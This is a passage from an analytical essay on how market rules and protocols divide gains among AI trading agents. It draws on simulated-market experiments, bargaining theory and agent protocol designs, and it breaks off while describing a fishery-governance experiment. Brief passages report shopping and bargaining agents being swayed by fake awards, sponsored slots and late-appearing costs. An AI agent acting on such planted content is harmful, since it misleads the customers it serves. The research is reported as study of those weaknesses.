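Anthropic's Project Deal tested different agents under fixed rules. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) instead varied the rules and kept the agents the same. Its simulated market had four buyers, who valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period and knew only its own value or cost and what had happened in earlier periods. The best possible result was three trades with a total surplus of 120.

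Chupilkin tested five rules of exchange with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), keeping the values, costs and payoff instructions the same. He ran ten five-period markets for each combination of model and rule.

| Rule | How agents trade | Possible surplus achieved | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | Sellers got more than half |
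| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept a standing offer or post one | 71.5% | Sellers got more than half |
| Posted offers | Sellers name final prices and buyers choose among them | 66.5% | Buyers got 83.7% |
| Posted bids | Buyers name final prices and sellers choose among them | 66.2% | Buyers got 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | Roughly even |

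Posted offers and posted bids are mirror images and almost equally efficient, but buyers got 83.7% of the surplus under one and 14.3% under the other. Three trades at a competitive price (65 to 70) would have given buyers 42% to 54%.

Surprisingly, the side that named the price did worse here, whereas in the hotel booking the side that made the only offer took most of the surplus. Chupilkin observes that agents often posted prices attractive enough for the other side to accept. The agents posting prices also had three rivals and could not see what the other side would pay, while the hotel faced a single traveller with no alternative. Knowing who names the price is therefore not enough to tell which side a rule favours.

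A platform that switched from posted offers to the call market would increase the total gain but leave its buyers worse off. Buyers collected about 56% of the possible surplus under posted offers. In the call market, they got less than half of the 88.6% that was realised, so at most about 44%.

Chupilkin concludes that changing the rules moved outcomes about as much as changing the model family did. His efficiency figures support this. Efficiency differed by 38 to 65 percentage points between a given model's best and worst rules, and by 20 to 54 points between the best and worst models under a given rule. Gemini, for example, achieved 100% efficiency in the call market and 35.2% in the double auction. But every market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment shows bias between buyers and sellers and does not test whether any of the rules favours strong agents over weak ones.

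Even a simple rule about who goes first has different effects in different markets. In the camera sales simulated for *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. In the supply-chain negotiations, buyers got 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when they went second.

Anyone who defends a rule as efficient also has to show that it is efficient with the agents that will use it. Stock exchanges use double auctions because human traders in them tend to find the price at which nearly all worthwhile trades happen. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reports on double auctions with 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers. Markets of GPT-5.4 mini agents achieved 79% to 91% of the possible surplus, depending on the round, while markets of the larger GPT-5.4 achieved 36% to 67%.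 The larger model's agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time, and many never closed a deal.

### A rule that rewards speed

A rule can apply equally to everyone and still favour some parties because of how agents behave under it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market of restaurants and building contractors that Microsoft researchers simulated. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and receive order proposals. They can pay for any proposal at any time, and no rule gives priority to proposals that arrive early.

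The customers' agents nevertheless chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for it, choosing the first contractor to respond 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In such a market, a restaurant could gain more from a faster agent than from better food or a lower price.

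Customers' total gain also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. It fell by 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

Most of the stronger models were much less biased by list position. When three identical businesses differed only in their place in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. This suggests that the platform could instead hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together. With the same agents and businesses, this would probably reduce the reward for speed but add a short wait. Bansal and colleagues did not test this rule.

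One could argue that the agents are at fault. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid and got 1.5% of the surplus. After training, the seller tested all the buyers before committing to one and got 84.7%. Better agents may therefore remove the bias without a rule change. But until most agents are that patient, a platform that keeps the rule is still deciding which businesses gain.

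### Whether newer models still do this

Nobody appears to have published the same proposal-order test on newer models, but several similar experiments from 2026 tested whether agents favour options listed first.

On short lists, position bias now seems to occur mostly in weak models and models that use little reasoning. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels in 3,600 tasks. Five small models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while models such as GPT-5.4 responded to price and quality. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions and found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly prefer early options. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between software tools with identical descriptions, and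 found that being listed first raised a tool's share by about 72 percentage points, although Claude preferred the second slot.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a fixed-agent test on newer models. It compares two versions of nine shopping sites, with the same products, prices and customer requests. One version was plain, and the other used common sales techniques such as sponsored slots and costs that appear late. Agents from five model families bought the best product for the customer in 78.6% of runs on the plain sites and 17.3% on the others. The researchers picked the promoted products at random, so promotion did not depend on quality.

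At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the main comparison, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In a general store with about 70 products per task, high effort raised its score under the sales techniques from 51.7% to 90.0%. But when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products on 88 pages, it stopped on the first page every time, even at high effort, and bought the best product in none of its 50 runs, compared with 90.0% on the plain version. Newer models seem better at comparing the options they see, but they can still stop too early when someone else decides which options come first.

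### Four hard cases

Many rules that could hurt weak parties also have a sensible purpose. Free-form language, for example, lets agents explain unusual needs. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, with 30 trials per condition, in which structured messages raised the success rate to 100%, from about 97% with one model and 93.3% with another. These differences are small, so efficiency is only a modest reason to prefer either format.

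Removing language from the bargaining did not consistently help buyers or sellers. The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini bargained against itself, but the split shifted towards sellers for two of Google's models, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. Manipulation is probably the greater danger for weak parties. In Bansal and colleagues' market, fake awards and certificates in a business's description drew extra payments from small models such as GPT-OSS-20B but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A free-text field therefore exposes a customer with a cheap agent to more risk.

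First-come priority is simple and lets a hotel sell its last room without waiting, but it gives the room to whoever has the fastest agent. The hotel could instead collect requests for a minute and draw lots. A minute's delay hardly matters for a room tomorrow night, so efficiency does not explain first-come priority here, though it might for goods whose price changes every second.

Deposits discourage buyers from reserving things they will not use. Suppose each hotel booking ties up 600 dirhams for three days. A small travel agency that borrows at 24% a year pays about 1.20 dirhams in interest, while a large one that borrows at 6% pays about 0.30. That difference hardly matters, but a small agency that has only 6,000 dirhams and cannot borrow can hold no more than ten rooms at a time, however good its agent is. To test the rule, a platform could lower the deposit and keep everything else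 the same. If cancellations barely rose, the larger deposit was mainly keeping small buyers out.

Identity certificates make impersonation harder, and Albayaydh and Zhao note that the Agent2Agent protocol now has signed "agent cards" for this purpose. A signed identity would not expose a fake restaurant award, which would need a separate check. If a certificate cost 500 dirhams a year, it would add 10 dirhams to each booking for a guesthouse with 50 bookings, and a hundredth of a dirham for a chain with 50,000. Small sellers would bear most of the burden, but customers with weak agents might benefit most, because those agents are the easiest to fool. Charging per booking would keep the protection and remove most of the guesthouse's disadvantage.

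## Why bargaining over rules may favour the stronger side

A large hotel chain hardly notices a yearly fee for an identity certificate, so it has no reason to want a charge per booking instead, even if that would spare a guesthouse most of the cost. If the two have to agree on the rule, the chain can simply refuse to change it. A general argument that bargaining over rules favours the stronger side starts from cases like this. It has four premises:

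1. The feasible protocols divide the surplus differently.
2. The parties can foresee, at least roughly, which protocol suits them.
3. The party that loses less from disagreement can hold out for the protocol it prefers.
4. Nothing that happens later undoes the choice.

If all four hold, the party with the better fallback tends to get the protocol it wants, and then takes a larger share of every deal made under it. "Stronger" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the experiments with AI models. The stronger party is the one that would lose less without an agreement about the rules, and it may not have the better agent.

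The first premise is the best supported. In Chupilkin's simulated markets, most of the surplus moved to the other side when the right to name prices did. Economics textbooks illustrate the same point with the ultimatum game, which is the single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the hotel example. CORE Econ's *The rules of the game* counts the right to make such an offer as a form of bargaining power.

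Chupilkin's result also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. The side that named the prices did worse, and many traders would have guessed the opposite. A company that runs thousands of simulated negotiations before it picks a protocol would find out which side the protocol favours, but a guesthouse probably would not. The company might then not even need to hold out for the protocol it wants, because the guesthouse would see no reason to object.

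### Knight and Krasner

The political scientist Jack Knight set out this argument in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992). Many theories at the time explained institutions, meaning lasting sets of social rules, by their benefits to everyone living under them. Knight observed that rules also affect how large a share each party gets. Self-interested parties will therefore seek the rules that give them the most, so a conflict over benefits becomes a conflict over rules. On his account, institutions are a by-product of that conflict, and unequal power shapes its outcome.

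Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, had described a similar pattern among governments in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He studied broadcasting, the division of the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). He argued that in these areas governments mostly disagreed about which efficient arrangement to choose, whereas a common explanation for failures of cooperation was that governments were stuck with an outcome all of them could improve on. Economists call the set of efficient arrangements the Pareto frontier, where no party can gain without another losing. Krasner attributed the arrangements governments ended up with to their interests and relative power.

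Governments never established joint rules for two of the four areas, broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was lopsided and they disagreed about basic principles. They did establish joint rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no government could set the rules alone. Two countries that transmit on the same frequency can disrupt each other's signals, however rich one of them is. The rules in these two areas still changed as national power changed.

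Moe points out in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) that even the weakest government in this account is better off with an agreement than without one, and that power only affects how the governments divide the gain. He makes much the same criticism of Knight. It also applies to the four premises, because a guesthouse that pays the annual fee still prefers the platform to no platform. Its complaint is that another workable rule would have left it with more.

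### A choice between two message formats

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives an example in which two parties must choose whether their AI agents will negotiate in free language or in structured messages. One party has a powerful proprietary model and does better with free language. The other uses a more limited open-source model and finds language expensive to process, so it prefers structured messages. If they choose different formats, the agents cannot deal with each other properly and each party loses 2.

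In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the party with the strong model.

| | Other party chooses free language | Other party chooses structured messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-model party chooses free language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Strong-model party chooses structured messages | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Agreement on either format is a Nash equilibrium, and both produce a total of 8. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each party chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that the strong-model party chooses free language. The other party then expects

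3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

from free language, and

−2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 7*p*

from structured messages. It is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which makes *p* 7/12. The same calculation for the strong-model party gives a probability of 5/12 that the other side chooses free language.

With those probabilities, the two choose different formats about 51% of the time. Each expects a payoff of 11/12, so their combined expected payoff is 11/6, compared with 8 when they agree. Either would have done better by giving in, since the less favoured party still gets 3 when they agree.

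One party wants free language because it owns the strong model, but owning that model does not help it win this contest. The two parties' payoffs are symmetric, so neither has more leverage.

### When one party can live with a mismatch

Madmon and Tennenholtz assume that both parties lose the same amount from a mismatch. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, change that amount for one side.

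Suppose the strong-model party has other customers who already accept free language. A mismatch now leaves it with 2 instead of −2, while the other party still loses 2. Both agreements remain equilibria, because the strong-model party gets 3 even under structured messages, more than the 2 it gets from a mismatch. But it now risks much less by insisting on free language.

Harsanyi and fellow economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare equilibria in this situation. For each equilibrium, they calculate what each party would lose if it alone switched to the other format, then multiply the two losses. They call the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominant.

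| Strong-model party's payoff from a mismatch | Product for free language | Product for structured messages |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 5 × 7 = 35 |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 7 = 7 |
| 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | No longer an equilibrium |

The products reflect how confident a party must be before it insists on its own format. In the original game, the strong-model party should choose free language if it thinks there is more than a 5/12 chance (about 42%) that the other party will too. If a mismatch is worth 2 to it, that threshold falls to 25%, while the other party's threshold for insisting on structured messages stays at 5/12. As long as both agreements remain equilibria, the comparison favours whichever party has the higher payoff from a mismatch, however small the difference.

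At 4, the strong-model party does better with free language whatever the other party chooses. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other party also chooses free language, and 4 instead of 3 if the other party does not. The other party can foresee this and accepts free language, because accepting gives it 3 and refusing gives it −2.

The result at 4 is much more secure than the result at 2. Risk dominance suggests what parties may do when they are unsure of each other's choice. If they can talk first, the weaker party can reply that its opponent would rather accept structured messages, worth 3, than walk away with 2. Economists call this reasoning the outside option principle.

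A good fallback may also be worth little if the other side cannot check it, since any trader can claim to have other customers waiting. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that, when fallbacks are private and independent of each other, a bargaining procedure can give a party a higher expected payoff for having a better fallback only if it sometimes fails to reach an efficient result. This weakens the third premise for two small traders who know little about each other. It matters less for a company such as Walmart, because its suppliers already know that it has thousands of others.

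### Letting a coin decide

The two pure equilibria in the original game are efficient but unequal. In the random equilibrium, both sides expect the same payoff, but the total is lower. Madmon and Tennenholtz show that a third party can equalise expected payoffs without lowering the total by tossing a coin to decide whether to recommend free language or structured messages to both sides. Each side then expects 4, and the total stays at 8.

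Nobody has to enforce the result. If the coin favours structured messages, the strong-model party knows that the other has received the same recommendation, so ignoring it would bring the strong-model party a payoff of −2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

A better fallback for one side can undermine the coin toss as a remedy. The strong-model party would still obey a toss that went against it if a mismatch were worth 2 to it, but if a mismatch were worth 4, it would ignore the toss and insist on free language. It might also refuse to toss the coin at all, because it has a good chance of getting 5 without doing so.

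People may not even agree that the coin toss is the fair solution. Nash's bargaining solution, with equal weights, favours the option with the highest product of the two parties' gains over the fallback, which here is a mismatch. In the original game, the toss scores 6 × 6, or 36, and either format scores 35. If the strong-model party gets 2 from a mismatch, the toss scores 2 × 6, or 12, and free language scores 15. Someone who thinks fairness means equal payoffs would still want the toss, but someone who follows Nash would now choose free language.

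*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) discusses disagreements about fairness between agents that different people train separately. In symmetric bargaining problems, the standards of fairness it considers all lead to the same equilibria. In asymmetric ones, they can rule out some unreasonable outcomes but still leave several reasonable ones for the agents to disagree about. Two agents that both want a fair protocol could therefore fail to agree on one.

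Madmon and Tennenholtz also describe a remedy that uses money. A mediator promises a bonus worth 8 to either party if it chooses free language and the other does not. Free language then becomes each party's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. But the opposite promise would bring about structured messages just as reliably, and the parties' combined payoff would again be 8. A mediator who looks only at that total has no reason to prefer either outcome, yet ends up deciding who gets 5 and who gets 3.

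### Buying a better rule

The economist Ronald Coase's work suggests that a weak party could pay for a rule that suits it better. Suppose one protocol produces a surplus of 100, of which the strong party gets 70 and the weak party 30. A neutral protocol would produce 120 and give each of them 60. The strong party would lose 10 by switching and the weak party would gain 30, so any payment between 10 and 30 from the weak party to the strong one would leave both better off. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain effectively and enforce their agreements will choose the efficient arrangement, whoever has more power.

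Payments can preserve the neutral protocol, but the strong party then collects its advantage as a separate sum. If the weak party pays 20, the strong party ends up with 80 and the weak party with 40. In the message-format game, payments would not change the format, because the weaker party would pay at most 2 for structured messages and the stronger would demand at least 2 to accept them.

Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, explain why the payment may never happen even when the total gain is large. Their main example is land in poor villages. Large farms tend to be less productive than small ones, so dividing up a landlord's holdings could increase output. But the landlord also employs the villagers and lends them money, and dividing the land would weaken his bargaining power over wages and credit. The villagers are too poor to compensate him in advance, and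 they cannot make a binding promise not to use their new bargaining power later. The landlord therefore keeps the land, and the village stays poorer than it could be.

A trading platform could be in the same position as the landlord. Suppose its protocol keeps sellers' reviews in a form that only the platform can read. An open format might increase sales for everyone, but sellers who could take their reviews elsewhere could demand lower fees in every later negotiation. The platform would want compensation for the lost fees at the start, before the sellers had earned anything from the change.

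In Busch and Muthoo's model, parties with slightly unequal bargaining power can still move to an efficient rule, but large inequality tends to block the move. A larger efficiency gain makes the move more likely. Unequal power can therefore keep the surplus small as well as change how the parties divide it.

Moe adds that these bargains are expensive to arrange, since somebody has to identify the losers, agree on sums and make the promises believable. AI may lower these costs. Obadia (2026), in a research programme document for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing the cost of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements, and *The Coasean Singularity* (2025) also predicts that agents will reduce these costs dramatically. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes such bargaining central to a hopeful vision of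 life with advanced AI.

Cheaper negotiation would help small traders who currently cannot afford to negotiate over rules. But it would not give them money to pay in advance, and it helps with commitment only if somebody enforces what the agents promise. Commitment seems to matter. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which people reached better collective outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them required a shift in power.

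The outcome also depends on who first gets agents that lower transaction costs. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that political elites are the people who face low transaction costs and bargain among themselves over policy, often at the expense of those whose costs are too high for them to take part. If the ten largest companies in a market had agents that could settle a protocol in an afternoon, and thousands of small sellers did not, easier bargaining could make the rules worse for the small sellers. The Coasean objection is strongest where all the affected parties can take part, make binding promises and raise the money.

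### Not knowing one's future role

People choosing rules may actually not know what roles they will have under them, as the earlier thought experiment for judging rules assumed. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this idea in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Someone who adopts a rule for a long series of decisions will sometimes win and sometimes lose. If she cannot predict when, she has no special interest to protect and will choose the rule that works best on average.

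Buchanan and Tullock list the conditions that must hold for someone to support a partisan rule instead. She must be able to foresee which issues will come up and how some of them would turn out under the best general rule. She must dislike at least one of those results, and another rule must improve it. Her gain must exceed what she would lose under that other rule on all the remaining issues, and everyone else must agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock accept that the earlier conditions may often hold, but they think the last two usually will not.

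Many participants in agent markets, however, know which role they will usually play. A hotel chain, for example, is nearly always the seller. Suppose a neutral protocol splits a surplus of 100 equally, while a partisan one gives sellers 60% but wastes a tenth of the surplus, leaving sellers with 54 and buyers with 36. A company that sells in 95% of its deals would average 53.1 under the partisan protocol and would prefer it. A wholesaler that sells in half of its deals would average 45 and would prefer the neutral one. A company would prefer the partisan protocol if it sells in more than about 78% of its deals.

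Companies are probably less sure how good their future agents will be. The strongest model this winter may fall behind by next summer, so a company should hesitate to back a protocol that greatly rewards the best model. This uncertainty matters more for a protocol that will last ten years than for one that two agents write just before a deal. Those two agents already know who is buying, who is selling and probably who is in a hurry. Role uncertainty therefore gives the least protection when agents set their rules deal by deal.

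General agreement is also a weaker safeguard than Buchanan and Tullock suggest. In the message-format game, when the other side can tolerate a mismatch, the weaker party agrees to free language because it would lose 5 by refusing. Its consent does not mean that the rule is neutral. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where one lasting group is clearly dominant when the rules are made. They write that, on economic grounds alone, such a group would never choose to give the others an equal part.

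### When the strong party needs the others

A strong party can hold out only if it can manage without the parties that reject its protocol. Krasner's account of the radio spectrum describes governments that could not manage without the others. Similarly, a marketplace that attracts travellers by listing nearly every hotel in a city loses much of its value if half the hotels stay away.

Weak parties can use this to their advantage by refusing together, even without better agents. In the extended message-format game, the strong-model party got 2 from a mismatch because it had other customers who accepted free language. If those customers all insisted on structured messages, its payoff from a mismatch would return to −2. The products for the two formats would tie again at 35, and both sides would find the coin toss attractive.

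A rule that requires everyone's consent strengthens even a single weak party. Buchanan and Tullock observe that under unanimity each participant has a monopoly on its own consent, which the others need. Each can then demand a large share of the benefit, and the rewards go to whoever seems most stubborn. But bargaining becomes much harder as the group grows, and agreement may become almost impossible. A guesthouse with a veto over a platform's rules could block a biased protocol, but the chain could also block a fair one. Either way, the existing protocol would stay in place.

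Evidence from international product standards suggests that organisation can matter more than economic power. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli used surveys of businesses in several countries and industries to study the private bodies that write these standards. Two of them, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, account for 85% of all international product standards. Büthe and Mattli found that influence depended on whether a country's standards organisations could supply information in time and speak with a single voice, not on the state's economic power.

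This finding conflicts with Krasner's emphasis on national power, although the two studies cover different bodies and different kinds of rules. It implies that a small traders' association with a worked-out proposal may have more influence than one would expect from its members' revenues. AI agents could help by collecting the views of thousands of sellers and combining them into one position.

Such a coalition is still fragile. The strong party can offer better terms to the first few members who leave, and each member will worry about being the last to accept. The strong party may also prefer a fight. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models parties that first spend money to improve their position, as companies do before a lawsuit or a strike. If one party is much stronger, the two may spend less on this preparation when they expect a conflict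 than when they expect to bargain. The stronger party can then prefer conflict, even though bargaining would avoid the cost of conflict once the money is spent.

### Leaving for another protocol

The fourth premise fails if traders who dislike a protocol can easily switch to another. A new platform could offer neutral rules and attract the guesthouses and small travel agencies that do badly under the old ones. The old platform might improve its terms just to prevent this.

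Network effects make it harder to leave a dominant protocol. A protocol has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each trader as more traders adopt it. Suppose a small travel agency makes 1,000 bookings a year through the dominant protocol and gains 40 dirhams on each, or 40,000 in total. A rival protocol would let it gain 50 per booking, but only a fifth of the hotels use it. If the agency switched completely, it would make 200 bookings and gain 10,000. Switching pays only once the rival covers more than 80% of the hotels. Every other agency faces the same calculation, so lock-in may keep them all on the dominant protocol even if they would all gain by moving together.

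The problem is much smaller if the agency can use both protocols. It would gain 50 on 200 bookings and 40 on the other 800, or 42,000 in total, so a second connection is worthwhile if it costs less than 2,000 a year. AI should make such connections cheaper, because models can write the software and translate between message formats. A message format by itself may therefore produce little lock-in. Reviews, deposits and certificates that only one platform recognises are harder to transfer. Hotels that do well under the dominant rules also have no reason to join the rival protocol, however cheap that is.

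Competition can also favour the strong. Moe describes the political scientist Lloyd Gruber's argument that some states are important enough to start an international institution without waiting for the others. The remaining states can then no longer keep the old situation and have to choose between joining and being left out. One of his examples is the North American Free Trade Agreement, where he argues that the United States and Canada went ahead and Mexico joined, although Mexico would have preferred no such institution. Moe cautions that other scholars may dispute this, since it is difficult to calculate what each country expected to gain.

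The same could happen to a guesthouse that gains 50 dirhams per booking under an open protocol. If the large chains and their customers move to their own protocol, trade on the open one may shrink until the guesthouse gains only 20 per booking there. The new protocol offers it 35, so it joins. The guesthouse chose freely between its two remaining options, but it is worse off than before the chains moved. This outright loss for the weaker side is the possibility that Moe found missing from Krasner.

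Shared rules can arise without negotiation, when traders copy what has worked for others. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) reviews models of how such habits spread, in which pairs of players each demand part of a resource and get it if their demands are compatible. Populations in these models are more likely to end up with equal demands than with unequal ones. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to a chain and a guesthouse, which differ in strength and may keep the same roles for years.

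*Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) models two groups that differ in power and want opposite norms. As one group becomes more powerful, its preferred norm wins from a wider range of starting points. But the weaker group's norm can still prevail if enough people already follow it, and lock-in would then protect that norm too. Small traders who want a neutral protocol therefore have the best chance of getting one before the market settles on a protocol, when a few thousand early users can still affect the outcome.

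## What happens when AI agents set their own rules

AI agents can already write a protocol together and start using it without a programmer, although these protocols mostly cover message formats. In some experiments, agents have also written contracts and laws that change what each agent earns. Most of these experiments tested whether agents can cooperate, and only some of the results are relevant to who gains when agents set the rules.

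### How two agents agree on a protocol

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system designed to make communication cheaper between agents built on different models. A language model can handle almost any request, but every call costs money and the model sometimes misreads what it receives. Ordinary software is cheap and exact, but somebody has to write it for each kind of message. Agora lets agents start in natural language and switch to software for exchanges they repeat often.

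A travel agency's agent and a guesthouse's agent could use it like this:

1. At first contact, they discuss a booking in ordinary language.
2. If they expect many similar bookings, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each message must contain and what it means. It might require a date, a number of guests and a price in dirhams with tax included.
3. They identify the document by its hash, a short code computed from its text, so no central body has to give it a name.
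4. For the next booking, the agency's agent sends the details along with the hash. If the guesthouse has a program for that document, the program answers. Otherwise its language model reads the document and answers.
5. Once these answers become expensive, the guesthouse's model writes a program to take over.
6. If the program fails, the agents go back to ordinary language.

Agents can also pass a document on, so two agents that have never met can use a protocol others wrote. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cut costs about fivefold.

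The Agent Network Protocol also has a layer in which agents negotiate which protocol to use. Researchers are still interested in the idea, but their interest is not evidence that it is used in commerce. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), which examines a range of agent protocols, presents Agora as a way for agents to move gradually from free conversation to fully specified exchanges.

An agreed message format probably does little harm to a small trader. Suppose a call to a language model costs 0.05 dirhams, and a program that handles the format instead costs 5 dirhams to write. The program pays for itself after 100 messages, which a chain with 50,000 bookings a year reaches on the first day. A guesthouse with 50 bookings a year would keep using its model, which would cost it only 2.50 dirhams a year.

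Defaults could matter more. A protocol document might also contain a market rule, for example that the hotel names one final price. If a chain wrote the first such document and thousands of agents already had programs for it, a traveller's agent trying to haggle would have to persuade each hotel to return to slower and more expensive conversation. Marro and colleagues did not study this problem. Their demonstrations covered data exchange and network coordination, and they looked at cost and scale rather than who gained from the documents.

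### Contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules that affect their own earnings. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models played four games in every possible combination, so strong and weak models often played each other.

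In each game, everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player has an incentive not to. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does. Without any added rule, the newer models nearly always defected.

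A contract can remove the temptation to defect. For example, it could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. A lone defector would then keep only 1 of its 3 points, and the player who cooperated would get 2 instead of 0. If both defected, the payments would cancel and each would still get 1. Cooperating would therefore earn 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player did.

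In the experiment, every agent proposed a contract and then voted for as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most votes won, but it took effect only if every agent signed it. Ties were broken at random. In another version, the agents designed a mediator, which plays on behalf of any agent that delegates the decision to it. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does.

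Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with two in which agents designed nothing. In the first, agents met the same partner repeatedly. In the second, called reputation here, they changed partners but could see how each new partner had behaved before. The table scales payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The reputation figures are for the simpler of two versions.

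| Added rule | Average | Highest-earning model | Lowest-earning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | GPT-5.2, 0.14 | GPT-4o, −0.13 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.65 | GPT-4o, 0.50 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Qwen3, 0.40 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.20 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | Gemini with reasoning, 0.87 | GPT-4o, 0.24 |
| Contract | 0.80 | Gemini without reasoning, 1.14 | GPT-4o, 0.45 |

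The two arrangements that agents designed themselves produced both the highest average payoffs and the widest gaps between models. GPT-4o did much better with contracts than with no added rule. But it did about as well under repeated play, which the researchers imposed, and probably worse with a mediator.

Weak models may lose partly because contracts and mediators are harder to understand than repeated play. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator even when that was its best move. Tewolde and colleagues did not run a version in which they wrote the contract and the agents only had to follow it, so their results do not separate the effect of self-set rules from the effect of complicated ones.

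The form of the contracts also left little room for bias. A contract could attach a payment to an action, but not to a particular player. If everyone cooperated, the payments cancelled, so no agent could write itself a larger share of the gains from cooperation. A model could come out ahead only when another player chose an action that the contract penalised. GPT-4o seems prone to choosing such actions, because it sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable" even after it had worked out which action was better. Mistakes like these probably partly explain why Gemini averaged more than 1. In Ostrom's terms, the researchers had fixed a constitutional rule that all contracts must treat players alike, and the agents could set only the rules below that level.

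The strongest models did not always gain the most either. Claude averaged 0.56 with contracts, less than Qwen3's 0.78, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. In the three-player game about paying for a public good, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. That average varied a great deal from run to run.

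Proposals from weaker models were more likely to be faulty. In two of the games, mediators designed by GPT-4o often failed to make cooperation stable. But one good proposal was usually enough, and in most combinations of game and rule, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time. A strong model may therefore win votes because its proposal is better for everybody, in which case it would influence the rules without biasing them in its own favour. Tewolde and colleagues do not compare what a model earned when its own proposal won with what it earned when another model's did, so their results do not show whether a model gains from having its own proposal chosen.

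In another simulation, users gradually switched to whichever model earned more. Cooperation under contracts and mediators rose to nearly 100%, mostly because the weak models lost their users. This is good for the market as a whole, but not for a company that cannot afford to switch.

### Laws for a shared fishery

Agents had much more freedom in the experiment that Rehm (2026) reports in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that falls short and has no savings drops out for good. The fish left in the lake double each round, up to the lake's capacity.

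After each catch, the agents discuss what to do and may write laws as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, move savings between agents, spend money from a common treasury or expel a member. Software first runs each proposal on a copy of the game and sends back any that break basic limits, for example by creating resources from nothing. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it.

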